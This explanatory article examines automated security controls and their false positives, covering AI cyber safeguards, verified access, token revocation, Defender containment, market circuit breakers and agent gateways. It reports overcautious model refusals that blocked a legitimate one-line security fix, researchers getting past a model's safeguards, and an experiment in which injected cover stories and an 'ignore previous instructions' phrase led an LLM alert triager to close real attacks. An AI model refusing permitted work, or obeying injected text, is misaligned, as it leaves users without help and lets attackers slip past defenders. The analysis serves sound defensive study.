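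OpenAI's figures instead measure how often a model refuses requests. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one cybersecurity test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher rate is an improvement if all the requests were harmful, but a model can also raise its refusal rate by refusing more requests from everyone, including legitimate users. Fortune notes that Astra might refuse to help someone find and fix a vulnerability, and that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had complained about such refusals.

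The most detailed complaint is an engineer's blog post, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). The engineer asked Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to look for easy security improvements in a product they were working on. It found a problem that could be fixed in one line, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer switched to GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, which confirmed the problem and helped fix it.

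Anthropic's own rules seem to permit the engineer's work, because they allow anyone to look for vulnerabilities in their own code and patch known issues. If the account is accurate, this was a clear false positive. One blog post can't show how common such cases are, but both companies accept that they happen. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work".

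The engineer also argues that the safeguards are pointless because criminals can use downloadable models that have none. This is a good argument when those models can do the same job. In June, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the downloadable Kimi K2.7, could identify the same ones, and called the work routine defence. After the US government responded to the researchers' report by restricting exports of Fable 5, Anthropic still trained the July classifier to block the behaviour. The block hindered harmless programmers and kept very little from attackers. The argument is much weaker for abilities that only the strongest models have, which the safeguards mainly exist to keep from criminals.

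### Silent and announced downgrades

When OpenAI began to reroute Codex traffic, notices appeared only in a test version of one Codex program, and the others were due to get them within days. Until then, users of the other programs could get an answer from GPT-5.2 while believing it came from GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI now says the retry option in Codex won't switch models silently. Anthropic tells users about every fallback and labels the answer with the model that produced it. Developers who use Claude through their own software have to set up the fallback themselves, but Anthropic tells them which classifier blocked a request.

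The argument for restricting users without telling them is that every notice gives an attacker some information about what the classifiers catch. A notice may also feel like an accusation to harmless users.

The case for announcing the switch is stronger, because a silent downgrade can cause harm. Suppose a programmer asks a model to check a payment system, a classifier flags the request, and a weaker model reports no problems. If the programmer doesn't know about the switch, they may release the software with a flaw that the stronger model would have found, rather than get a second opinion. Users also can't report a mistake they don't know about, so a company that downgrades them silently loses one of its best sources of information about false positives.

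Purview's audits are also silent, but they are easier to defend on this point because they don't change the result of the employee's work. The objection to them is about privacy.

### Verified access as a remedy

Both companies offer looser limits to security workers who verify their identity. In the earlier formulas, verification lowers the base rate of attackers. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask for help with a certain kind of exploit is an attacker, and verification turns away 99% of attackers and 10% of honest applicants. Only about one in 90,000 of those who pass is an attacker, so the company can safely answer many more of their requests. Applicants to Anthropic also describe their security work, so the decision again takes some account of the "operational need" that McGraw's early model weighed against risk.

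OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates how the access levels worked in May. An ordinary user who asked for a demonstration of a published vulnerability, to check that a fix worked, got a warning or a refusal. A verified user got the demonstration, but help with trying it on a live system required a special model with stricter vetting.

OpenAI now calls its scheme Daybreak, with a basic level called Blue and a higher one called Red. OpenAI says Blue removes the guardrails that screen GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity requests, but this may not change much for the riskiest requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports a test in which the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of a set of cyber requests and the Blue version 2%. A likely explanation is that verification removed the outside checks while the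 model's own training still led it to refuse. Blue doesn't loosen the limits on GPT-6 Astra, so verified users have to choose between the strongest model and looser safeguards.

The first drawback of verification is delay. Anthropic aims to answer applications to its Cyber Verification Program within seven business days, and access to its Mythos models through other companies' cloud services takes about five more. A security firm can plan for this, but waiting that long for a one-line fix makes little sense, which is why the engineer above objected.

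The engineer also objected to handing over an identity card or passport, and to losing any exemption from having Anthropic store their data. The programme does require data retention, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for now, so the second objection is only partly right.

Individuals in OpenAI's scheme need a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key. Requiring a key is sensible, because a thief who took over a verified account would also get its looser limits. But it adds to the burden on users. Someone who loses all their keys and recovery codes may lose the account permanently, and recovery with a saved code includes a 48-hour wait.

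Verification also has false positives. Anthropic may turn down organisations because of the country they operate in, or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Individuals can get only the lowest of its three levels. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed. OpenAI has also removed some verified users because of a technical error in its process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but didn't guarantee they would regain access.

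These schemes work best for people who do security work every week at an established organisation. They do much less for an ordinary programmer who runs into the safeguards twice a year, so they can't replace more accurate classifiers.

### When uncertainty is enough

ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 and, if the estimate is uncertain, gives them the restricted version meant for teenagers. Unlike the systems above, it can therefore restrict someone without any sign of risk. An adult can get the full version back by proving their age.

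Judging this choice takes two error rates: the share of adults who end up in the restricted version and the share of minors who don't. A single accuracy figure would hide the trade-off between them. Suppose 1,000 people use a service and 100 of them are under 18. These numbers are invented:

| Rule | Minors restricted | Minors missed | Adults restricted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict if probably under 18 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
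| Restrict unless probably an adult | 95 | 5 | 180 |

The second rule misses far fewer minors, but about two-thirds of the people it restricts are adults. Its value depends on how much the restricted version protects teenagers and how much it takes away from adults. New users are likely to fare worst because the software has little to base an estimate on, just as sign-in scores are unreliable for people with no history.

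Waiting is also unlikely to end this restriction. A risky week at work passes, but an adult who is hard for the software to classify may remain so for as long as they use the service. The practical way out is to prove their age, so the software's uncertainty most affects adults who have no suitable documents or don't want to share them.

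## Cutting access within seconds

When a risk score rises far enough, the system may have to revoke access it has already granted. This is harder than refusing a new sign-in, because an intruder who holds a token may keep access after an administrator disables the account.

### Why a token outlives the account

An application that signs in to a Microsoft work account gets an access token and a refresh token. It sends the access token with each request to a service such as Exchange (email) or SharePoint (files). The access token usually lasts 60 to 90 minutes, and when it expires, the application uses the refresh token to get a new one. In most cases, Entra applies the employer's access policies only during this exchange.

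ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), an independent test by a German security company, explains the resulting gap. The service checks an access token by verifying Entra's signature and reading the expiry time and permissions written in the token, without checking with Entra whether the account has changed. If an administrator disables the account and cancels its refresh tokens, the intruder can't get another access token, but the current one can keep working for up to 90 minutes, long enough to download 4,500 files at the opening example's rate of 50 a minute.

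One remedy is to shorten the token's life. Five-minute tokens would limit the gap to five minutes. But if a company has 10,000 employees who each use five applications, those applications would contact Entra 600,000 times an hour, instead of 50,000 with one-hour tokens. An Entra outage would also soon lock everyone out. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks".

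Another remedy is for the service to check the token with the sign-in service at every use. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind these tokens, defines a way to do this. The result would always be current, but every request would need an extra round trip. Microsoft considers this too much overhead at its scale, so Entra doesn't offer it.

The remaining option is for the sign-in service to tell the others when something changes. Microsoft calls its version continuous access evaluation.

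### Telling every service

Under continuous access evaluation, Entra sends a message to participating services when any of five things happens:

- someone deletes or disables the account
- the password changes
- an administrator turns on multifactor authentication for the user
- an administrator cancels all the user's refresh tokens
- Entra rates the user as high risk

The next time the application presents its access token, the service finds the message and refuses the token, even though it hasn't expired. The application then goes back to Entra, which rechecks the account and prompts the user to sign in again. In an example from Microsoft, a user loses access with 75 minutes left on the token because Entra flagged the user's credentials as leaked.

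Services can also report back to Entra. If an employer allows access only from certain internet addresses, the service keeps a copy of that rule, so it can refuse a token used from any other address without waiting for a message from Entra.

Microsoft based this system on the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, a standard from the OpenID Foundation. The profile is part of the wider Shared Signals Framework, which lets one company's sign-in service send signed messages to another company's application. A message names a user or session and a type of event, such as "session revoked" or "credential change". It only reports the event, and the receiving application decides whether to end the session, ask for another check or do nothing. In principle, an employer could use such messages to cut someone off from a dozen suppliers' products at once.

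ERNW measured how long Microsoft's services took to refuse a token after an event:

| Service or event | Delay |
| --- | --- |
| SharePoint and Teams, most events | 10 to 40 seconds |
| Exchange | often up to 5 minutes |
| Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to data in many Microsoft services | a few seconds to several minutes |
| High user risk | often 2 to 5 minutes, even at the faster services |
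| Use from a forbidden network | immediate |

These figures are rough because ERNW measured each combination only three times and checked every ten seconds. Microsoft warns of delays of up to 15 minutes.

High user risk is the most important event for risk-triggered control, but it is also the slowest because Entra has to compute the score before it can send anything. According to Microsoft's documentation, SharePoint doesn't support this event, so a high rating alone may not stop an intruder who is downloading files from it. Suspending the account, as the employer did in the opening example, is more dependable because it triggers a different event. Even then, a 40-second delay would let the intruder take about 33 more files.

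### Services and tokens the messages don't reach

The gaps in coverage matter more than the delays. ERNW obtained tokens it could inspect for 740 Microsoft services and internal components, and only 33 supported continuous access evaluation. The exceptions included Azure Key Vault, where companies keep passwords and encryption keys. Other companies' services have no public way to join. Microsoft has been adding its own services, most recently Power Platform in August 2026, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) calls the coverage disappointing more than four years after the launch.

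Even a service that supports early cancellation will accept an ordinary token. The application chooses which kind to request, and ERNW found that Microsoft's own applications regularly request ordinary ones. A thief with a stolen refresh token can also request an ordinary access token, which these messages can't cancel. An employer can prevent this by requiring refresh tokens that work only on the device that received them.

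Continuous evaluation can make a theft worse. Entra lets these tokens last up to 28 hours because it can cancel them early, so an intruder who triggers none of the five events could keep access for more than a day. Only seven of the 33 services in ERNW's test issued such long-lived tokens, and an employer can bring their lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

The delay also depends on the type of response. Suppose a company responds to a high score by removing the person from the group that can open its financial records. Microsoft says that changes to group membership can take up to a day to reach services such as SharePoint, unless an administrator also cancels the user's sessions. This partial restriction could therefore take effect much later than a full suspension.

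### From combined alerts to containment

Cancelling tokens works for cloud services, but ransomware gangs also use stolen administrator passwords to move between computers inside a company's own network, which doesn't require a cloud token. Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption tries to stop them by containing the accounts and devices they use.

According to Microsoft, the software combines signals from several of the company's security products. A password reset at 4 a.m. could be the work of an administrator on a night shift, but an innocent explanation is much less likely if a network scan and an attempt to tamper with security software follow within minutes. Once the combined signals give "high confidence" that an attacker is using an account or device, the software acts without waiting for approval. Microsoft's explanation doesn't include a number for "high confidence", so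 it is hard for a customer to apply the cost rule from the section on thresholds.

To contain a user, Defender sends a policy to every device it protects, and each device enforces the policy itself. Depending on the attack, the devices may refuse the account's sign-ins, block its access to files over the network, filter the remote commands it can send, or end sessions it has already started. This works even against an administrator account with access to the whole network. Disabling an account is less secure because companies usually do it in their central directory, and an attacker who controls the directory server can turn the account back on.

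Microsoft describes two attacks from 2023. In June, attackers got into an industrial engineering company on a Sunday evening. About half an hour after their activity began, they used a stolen account to try to encrypt the company's devices. Defender had already contained the account, so the protected devices blocked the attempt. The attackers tried other accounts later that day and failed again.

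In August, attackers reset the password of a medical research lab's main administrator account at about 4 a.m. on a Friday. Defender contained the account and stopped their scan of the network. Staff still had to end the attackers' sessions on two servers and disable the account in the directory. Since September 2023, Defender has been able to end such remote sessions automatically.

Microsoft chose both cases, and they don't show how often the software missed an attack or contained an innocent person. A large count of disrupted attacks wouldn't show this either, unless it came with the number of wrongful containments and the number of attacks that got through. In both cases the attackers worked from a device that didn't run Defender, so the protection depended on how many of the targeted company's other devices ran it.

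### Exclusions, trial runs and undo

An administrator can exclude users from automatic containment, or exempt a group of devices by setting its automation level to "no automated response". Microsoft advises against excluding users and recommends exempting only a limited number of devices. A company may still want to exclude the account that runs its backups, because an interruption could be harmful. But attackers would like to control that account for the same reason, so an excluded account needs some other limit, such as permission to sign in from only one machine.

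Other software can undo containment by accident. Some companies regularly run a script to check that every current employee has a working account. Microsoft warns that such a script could re-enable an account during an attack, just after Defender had disabled it.

Before turning on automatic containment, a company would ideally run it in an audit mode, like the test mode in Purview's quick set-up. Microsoft's set-up guide for attack disruption covers exclusions and permissions but not such a trial. Audit mode is good at finding repeated mistakes, such as flagging a security scanner as an intruder every week, but much worse at measuring a low error rate. Most companies would probably need years to record 30 containments, and even if they checked all 30 and found only real attacks, the true share of mistakes could still be nearly 10%.

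Undoing a containment takes a few clicks. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, Defender labels the contained users and devices on the incident page. In the version for smaller businesses, someone with the Security Administrator role can then release them.

If the software disabled the account, the user may have to wait longer. According to Microsoft, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise a re-enabled account, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. If an administrator notices a mistake and re-enables the account after ten minutes, the employee may therefore be without email for 45 to 50 minutes in total.

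### How fast intruders move

The half hour in the engineering company's case would have given an analyst time to step in, though perhaps not on a Sunday evening. AI agents can work much faster. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that the agent behind a ransomware attack called JadePuffer rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. At that pace, an agent could rewrite its code about four to ten times in the two to five minutes that Microsoft's services often took to respond to high user risk.

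However, 31 seconds is how long one step took in one attack, not the time from break-in to damage. The attack also seems to have been clumsy. An analyst told Axios that the model may have made up the bitcoin address, and that the attack did not encrypt the victim's data in a way that would allow recovery.

There is better evidence that such attacks are becoming common. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post of 24 November by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) summarises its findings in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers are using software that security testers built to probe networks with AI agents, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little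 to run. But they exploit familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC says good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* adds that the security company Infrawatch found 8,105 machines running such software. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers.

The NCSC's findings support faster responses, but they also show that companies have better options than speed. An intruder can't use a leaked password that the company has already changed, however fast the agent is. The NCSC's advice, listed in the same article, includes limiting the rate of requests from each account, token and session. A company can do this without judging whether a user is malicious, and the limit slows an intruder from the first minute.

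The agents are also noisy, which makes them easier to detect, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. Defenders can exploit the noise by planting a honeytoken, a fake password or key in a place where no legitimate user should look. An agent that searches everything is likely to find it and try it.

A honeytoken can justify an immediate response because it raises so few false alarms. As an invented example, suppose one account in 10,000 is compromised, and a honeytoken flags a fifth of compromised accounts and one in a million innocent ones. A flag then multiplies the odds of compromise by 200,000, from 1:9,999 to about 20:1. The honeytoken would miss most intruders, but about 95% of the accounts it flagged would be compromised.

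The NCSC's David Chismon, a co-author of the post, has warned that autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

### A test of faster responses

The best independent comparison of automatic and human responses comes from the simulated company in Canale. It doesn't test Microsoft's product, but it does count both the attacks contained and the mistakes. Canale tried three policies on a two-day run that included 73 attacks:

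| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic at 80% confidence | Automatic at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 | not reported |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes | not reported |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 | not reported |
| Automatic actions per day | none | 16 | 14 |
| Wrongful automatic actions per day | none | 2 | 1.3 |

Under the automatic policies, a language model classified each alert. With the 80% threshold, the system immediately isolated the account or device if the model was at least 80% confident that the alert was malicious. The system closed alerts that the model classified as harmless and sent everything else to a person.

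The automatic policy contained fewer attacks because the model closed alerts about real attacks, and nobody looked at those alerts again. In other tests on the same two days, the earlier stages of the system detected 39 attacks, but the models then closed every alert for 12 to 17 of them. That roughly matches the difference of 15 between 32 and 17.

The median times make the automatic policy look better than it was, because they leave out the attacks it never contained. Human review contained 32 attacks, about 16 of them within 28.7 minutes, which is nearly as many as the automatic policy ever contained. Automation was still valuable in the first few minutes, when an intruder may do the most damage.

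Attackers could make the model's mistakes more common. In another of Canale's experiments, a simulated attacker wrote text into fields it controlled, such as the name of a program, and retried after seeing the verdict. Commands such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked, but cover stories did, including a claim that the site reliability team had authorised the program for an urgent fix. Of the attacks that the smaller model hadn't already closed, the attacker got it to close 22% on the first try and 56% within eight tries.

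The obvious fix is to let the software isolate accounts but not close the riskiest alerts. Canale's recommended system applies only the second part, sending those alerts to analysts regardless of the model's output. In three simulated runs, it detected 127 attacks, of which 102 were certain to reach an analyst. The model lost none of the other 25, but it lost four attacks in three later runs. Canale didn't combine this rule with automatic containment.

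A company that didn't let the model close any alerts would have to review many more of them. At five minutes each, 76 reviews a day would take over six hours, which is a lot for a company of 200 people.

Raising the confidence threshold to 95% reduced wrongful actions by about a third and correct ones by about a tenth. That looks worthwhile if isolating an innocent engineer is disruptive. But unless a company knows how many attacks the stricter policy contained, it can't tell how much protection it would lose.

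The share of wrongful actions, two in 16 (12.5%), would probably be far higher at a real company, because the simulated company had about 49 attacks a day. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and false alarms stayed the same, about 93% of automatic actions would affect harmless people or devices. The human response times are also uncertain, because Canale drew them from an assumed distribution instead of timing real analysts.

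### A brief hold or a lasting lockout

These results support letting software act first when its action is brief, narrow and easy to reverse, but not letting it lock someone out until they manage to get help. Canale similarly recommends automatic action only when confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage.

The cost rule from the section on thresholds shows why a short hold and a day-long lockout need different evidence. Suppose an analyst will look at an alert within half an hour. Holding the account until then costs an innocent employee $25 of work and prevents $25,000 of damage if there is an intruder, so the hold is worthwhile when the chance of compromise is above about 0.1%. A day-long lockout costs the employee $500. If it prevents another $25,000 of damage, it is worthwhile only above about 2%. The analyst has time to phone the employee before deciding on the longer lockout,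 so the company can base that decision on better evidence than the original score.

A hold is narrow if it removes only what the intruder needs. If an account suddenly downloads hundreds of files, the software could block downloads but leave email working so the employee can read the notice about the hold and reply. For ransomware, blocking remote access to files may be enough to stop the encryption while the employee keeps working on their own computer.

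How easily a cut can be reversed also depends on the method. Cancelling a session can interrupt a genuine user only briefly, because they can sign in again with a passkey. Disabling the account for ten minutes disrupts work for longer than that if email takes another 35 to 40 minutes to return. Some effects are permanent, such as losing unsaved work when the software ends a session.

A company must also decide what happens if nobody reviews the hold in time. If the hold expires, an intruder who breaks in on a Sunday evening can wait it out. If it continues until someone responds, the user may be locked out for much longer than intended. A better default is to end the hold when the user signs in with a passkey or security key. An employee who is stealing files could pass that check, so for suspected insiders the company needs either an analyst on duty or a hold narrow enough to leave in place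 all weekend.

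## Halting work in progress

Refusing a sign-in leaves everything as it was, but halting a job can leave it half-finished, which can be worse than never starting it. Suppose an AI agent is paying 200 employees and software stops it after 120 payments. Eighty employees have not been paid, and if someone restarts the job from the beginning, the other 120 will be paid twice.

A halt can also change how people behave before and after it. The best measurements of this come from stock exchanges, which stop trading automatically and keep second-by-second records.

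### Price bands on US shares

US exchanges pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too fast, under a scheme introduced after the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016), a staff paper from the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains the rules that applied in 2015.

Each share had a reference price, which started at the day's opening price. Whenever the average price over the last five minutes differed from the reference by at least 1%, that average became the new reference. For large companies and heavily traded funds, the allowed band was 5% on either side of the reference for most of the day and 10% in the first 15 minutes and the last 25. If the best offer from sellers stayed at the bottom of the band for more than 15 seconds, or the best bid from buyers stayed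 at the top, trading in that share stopped everywhere for at least five minutes.

If the reference price is $100 at 11 a.m. and sellers are offering the share at $95, buyers have 15 seconds to take up those offers before trading pauses. Because the reference price moves with the share price, a share can lose 20% over a day without a pause if it falls slowly enough.

### Mispriced funds on 24 August 2015

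On 24 August 2015, the most heavily traded US fund, which tracks the S&P 500 index of large companies, was down more than 5% before the market opened, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). There were 1,278 trading pauses that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares. Those 327 products averaged more than three pauses each, while 80% of exchange-traded products had none.

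An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds a basket of shares, and its price should be close to the value of those shares. Traders normally keep it close by buying the fund when it is too cheap and selling the shares it holds. That morning, safeguards meant to prevent a sell-off kept nearly half of the underlying securities from trading at the New York Stock Exchange's open, so traders had trouble working out what many funds were worth. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* quotes the SEC's chair as saying that some funds traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings.

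Late openings can't fully explain the swings, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 also swung wildly, even though all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time. Many shares were also falling fast. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* quotes the SEC's finding that more than 40% of Nasdaq-100 companies fell at least 10% below their previous close in the first 15 minutes.

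These figures also do not show that the pauses caused the mispricing. Gerig and Murphy treat a pause as a sign that a price has already moved sharply. In their sample of 926 ETFs, the quarter with the biggest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest, and the quarter that lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely as the quarter that lost the fewest. This suggests that a rush of trading met a shortage of people willing to take the other side. The late openings show more clearly that stopping one part of a connected system can leave the parts still running without information they need.

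### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a halt for its whole stock market in January 2016. If the CSI 300 index moved 5% from its previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7%, trading stopped for the rest of the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, give the times at which falling prices triggered it:

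| | Monday 4 January | Thursday 7 January |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% fall, 15-minute halt | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| 7% fall, market closed | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

The market opened at 9:30, so on the Thursday people could trade for only about 13 minutes. Regulators suspended the breaker from the next day.

Many people blamed a "magnet effect", in which an approaching halt makes traders rush to sell. Someone who needs to sell a lot of shares would normally spread the sales over several hours. If trading may stop soon, it is safer to sell at once, which pushes the price towards the threshold. China's thresholds were close together, so when the market reopened after the first halt, a further fall of only about two percentage points would close it for the day.

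Jian and colleagues tested for the magnet effect using second-by-second data on index futures (contracts to buy or sell the index later at a fixed price). As the index neared a threshold, the futures were no more likely to fall from one moment to the next, and ordinary volatility didn't rise. Both results count against the effect. But sudden price jumps became more likely, and traders' demand for immediate deals grew while the supply of waiting orders didn't. In a period without the breaker, when the index moved far enough to have triggered one, jumps didn't become more likely near the threshold.

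That comparison is good evidence for a magnet effect, but the breaker stopped trading on only two days, which may have been unusual for other reasons. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied the same two days and concluded that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed price adjustments. Earlier research is divided, and most of it concerns limits on single shares. On balance, people seem likely to rush when they know the threshold, are close to it and expect a long halt.

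Announced thresholds could have the same effect in workplaces. An employee who plans to take files and knows that a warning comes before a block has a reason to copy the rest as soon as the warning appears.

### What a gateway checks

An AI agent acts through tools, which are programs that let it do things like send an email, edit a database or make a payment. A gateway between the agent and its tools decides whether each request may go through. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes Amazon's version, which keeps the rules outside the agent's code so that a security team can change them without changing the agent.

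By default, Google's gateway blocks any tool that the company using it hasn't registered, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*. Its rules can depend on the agent, the tool it requests, and whether that tool only reads data or can destroy it. Google Cloud's *IAM policies overview* recommends starting in a dry-run mode that records forbidden requests without blocking them.

Risk scores can also feed into these decisions. Since June 2026, Amazon's rules have been able to use confidence scores from checks for sensitive data and for planted instructions that try to redirect the agent (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). The customer sets the threshold for blocking.

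Some vendors want gateways to assess an agent's purpose too. An SC Media article based on interviews and posts from the security company Saviynt describes an agent that should look up one salesperson's deals but requests everyone's and then filters them. The goal is legitimate, but the agent has read records it didn't need. A gateway can catch this only by inferring what the user wanted, and requests are often ambiguous. For example, "Clean up my folders" could mean tidying them or deleting them.

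A gateway can refuse one step without halting the whole job. Claude Code does the same in "auto mode", where a classifier checks riskier actions before they happen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person. If nobody is available, it ends the process.

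False positives do much less harm when the system refuses a single step instead of ending the whole job. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. If every wrongful block ended the job, and blocks were independent, about 55% of harmless jobs with 200 actions would fail. With auto mode, each wrongful block usually leads to one retry. The classifier also let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

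### Why an agent can't answer a step-up check

Whether an extra identity check can work for an agent depends on whose identity the agent uses. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* describes three arrangements:

- An agent that reads a user's email on the user's behalf works with the user's identity, so Entra can ask the user for a phone approval.
- An agent that compiles a report every night may have an identity of its own. Nobody is there to answer a check, and the only response available is to block the agent.
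- An agent that works as a "digital worker", with its own mailbox and user account, can't answer a check either, so blocking is again the only option.

Requiring a second secret key from the agent wouldn't solve the problem. A phone approval can stop a thief who doesn't have the phone, but an agent misled by a malicious web page still has all its keys and would pass the check while doing the wrong thing.

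The signals that make a person's sign-in look suspicious don't work well for agents either. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that an identity industry group planned to extend its risk framework to agents but found that agents needed a separate one. Agents have no fixed location, may exist for only seconds, and are easy to copy in large numbers, so "impossible travel" means little for them.

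Microsoft instead compares an agent with its own past behaviour. It looks for access to unfamiliar resources, a spike in sign-ins, failed attempts to access things the agent isn't authorised to use, and work on behalf of a user who is already rated risky. It then rates the agent's risk as low, medium or high, and a ready-made policy blocks agents rated high. An administrator can mark the agent as safe, dismiss the risk or disable the agent.

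These rules act more slowly than a gateway. All the detections run after the event, and agents, like people, can often keep using an access token until it expires. A block can therefore take effect at any point in a job, such as after the agent has charged a customer but before it has placed the order. The block also doesn't cover resources that the agent reaches with an API key (a fixed password for software) instead of an Entra token.

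Computer Weekly's *Why AI agents are triggering a rethink of enterprise identity* raises but doesn't settle the question of what should happen when an account is locked while its agent is hours into a task. One answer is to define safe stopping points in advance. The payroll agent could finish the payment it is making, record who has been paid, and then stop. This works if the agent is only behaving oddly, but if an attacker controls it, letting it make even one more payment may be too risky.

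### The lost deposit

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that designers of agent security judge a halt by whether it was correct and overlook what it does to the user. In their example, a user asks an AI assistant to secure a rental flat. The assistant may send the required documents and pay a holding deposit, which the user loses if the application isn't completed.

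The assistant pays the deposit, which takes the flat off the market. It then hands the paperwork to the letting agency's agent, which demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects that this exceeds the assistant's permissions and ends the task. The user's data is safe, but the deposit is gone, the application is incomplete, and the user has only a generic error message.

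One objection is that a person who refused the same demand might also lose the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman reply that a person could negotiate, complain to someone senior, or decide that the flat is worth the loss of privacy, whereas the monitor makes that choice for the user. They want the system to show the user a short summary before it stops, covering what is complete, what it has undone, what is pending and what is irreversible, so that the user can choose which loss to accept.

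The example is a good argument against ending the whole task, but a weaker one against refusing a single action. A monitor that worked like Claude Code's auto mode would block the transfer of the bank history and let the assistant ask the agency whether it would accept payslips instead. The assistant could also have asked for the list of documents before paying.

Leaving the choice to the user also has a risk, because a fraudulent agency could take a deposit and then demand sensitive documents, relying on the user's reluctance to lose the money. The summary should therefore state both that the demand is unusual and what refusing it would cost. The user may also be asleep when a decision is needed, a practical problem that Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge.

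### Setting the threshold by reversibility

Bhatia and Neuman argue that the harder an action is to reverse, the more confident a system should be that the user wants it. Earlier work treated irreversibility as one of several factors in an action's risk, but they would make it the main one.

The cost rule from the section on thresholds supports much of this. Suppose stopping a harmless action costs $5 of someone's time, and deleting the wrong folder costs $1,000 without a backup and $20 with one. Stopping the deletion is then worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 0.5% when there is no backup, or 20% when there is one.

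However, the rule depends on the loss that remains after recovery, which isn't quite the same as reversibility. Deleting a worthless file is irreversible but does no harm. Shutting down a clinic's booking system is reversible, but patients may miss appointments while it is down. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) makes the same point and treats reversibility as a separate question from severity.

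One scheme sorts agents' actions into five classes, from R0, which includes actions that only read data, to R4, which includes sending content to outsiders. An action counts as fully restorable only if someone saved the earlier state, whoever is undoing the action already has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message doesn't undo it, because outsiders may already have seen it.

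In draft ratings of 536 real tools, 203 fell outside R0, and 115 of those were in R4. The ratings are uncertain. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 tools with the help of an AI model, the new ratings matched the draft for only 75, and most of the others were rated harder to reverse.

Undoing an agent's edit can do damage even when it looks simple. In tests with files, restoring the saved copy also erased changes someone else had made after the edit. A safer procedure merged the two versions when the changes were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping changes for a person to sort out.

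Better information about reversibility doesn't necessarily reduce interruptions. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs, a rule based on their reversibility classes would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. In a set of 29 successful attacks, the class-based rule covered all 29 harmful actions, compared with 18 for the simpler rule, but only because it treated visits to web pages as a possible way for data to leak.

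### Approving without reading

A system that is unsure what the user wants can ask, but Bhatia and Neuman consider approval a poor measure of intent. Software can confirm afterwards that a payment stayed under its limit, but not that the user meant to make it, because software can't observe what the user was thinking. Clicks and later feedback show what people put up with, and feedback also depends on how things turned out. A developer who uses approval rates to set a threshold may therefore be measuring users' complacency rather than their intent.

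Published figures suggest this is a serious problem. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% the company reported earlier in the year. The high rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve those too.

In a more telling experiment from the same article, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells auto mode, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but the gap is still very large.

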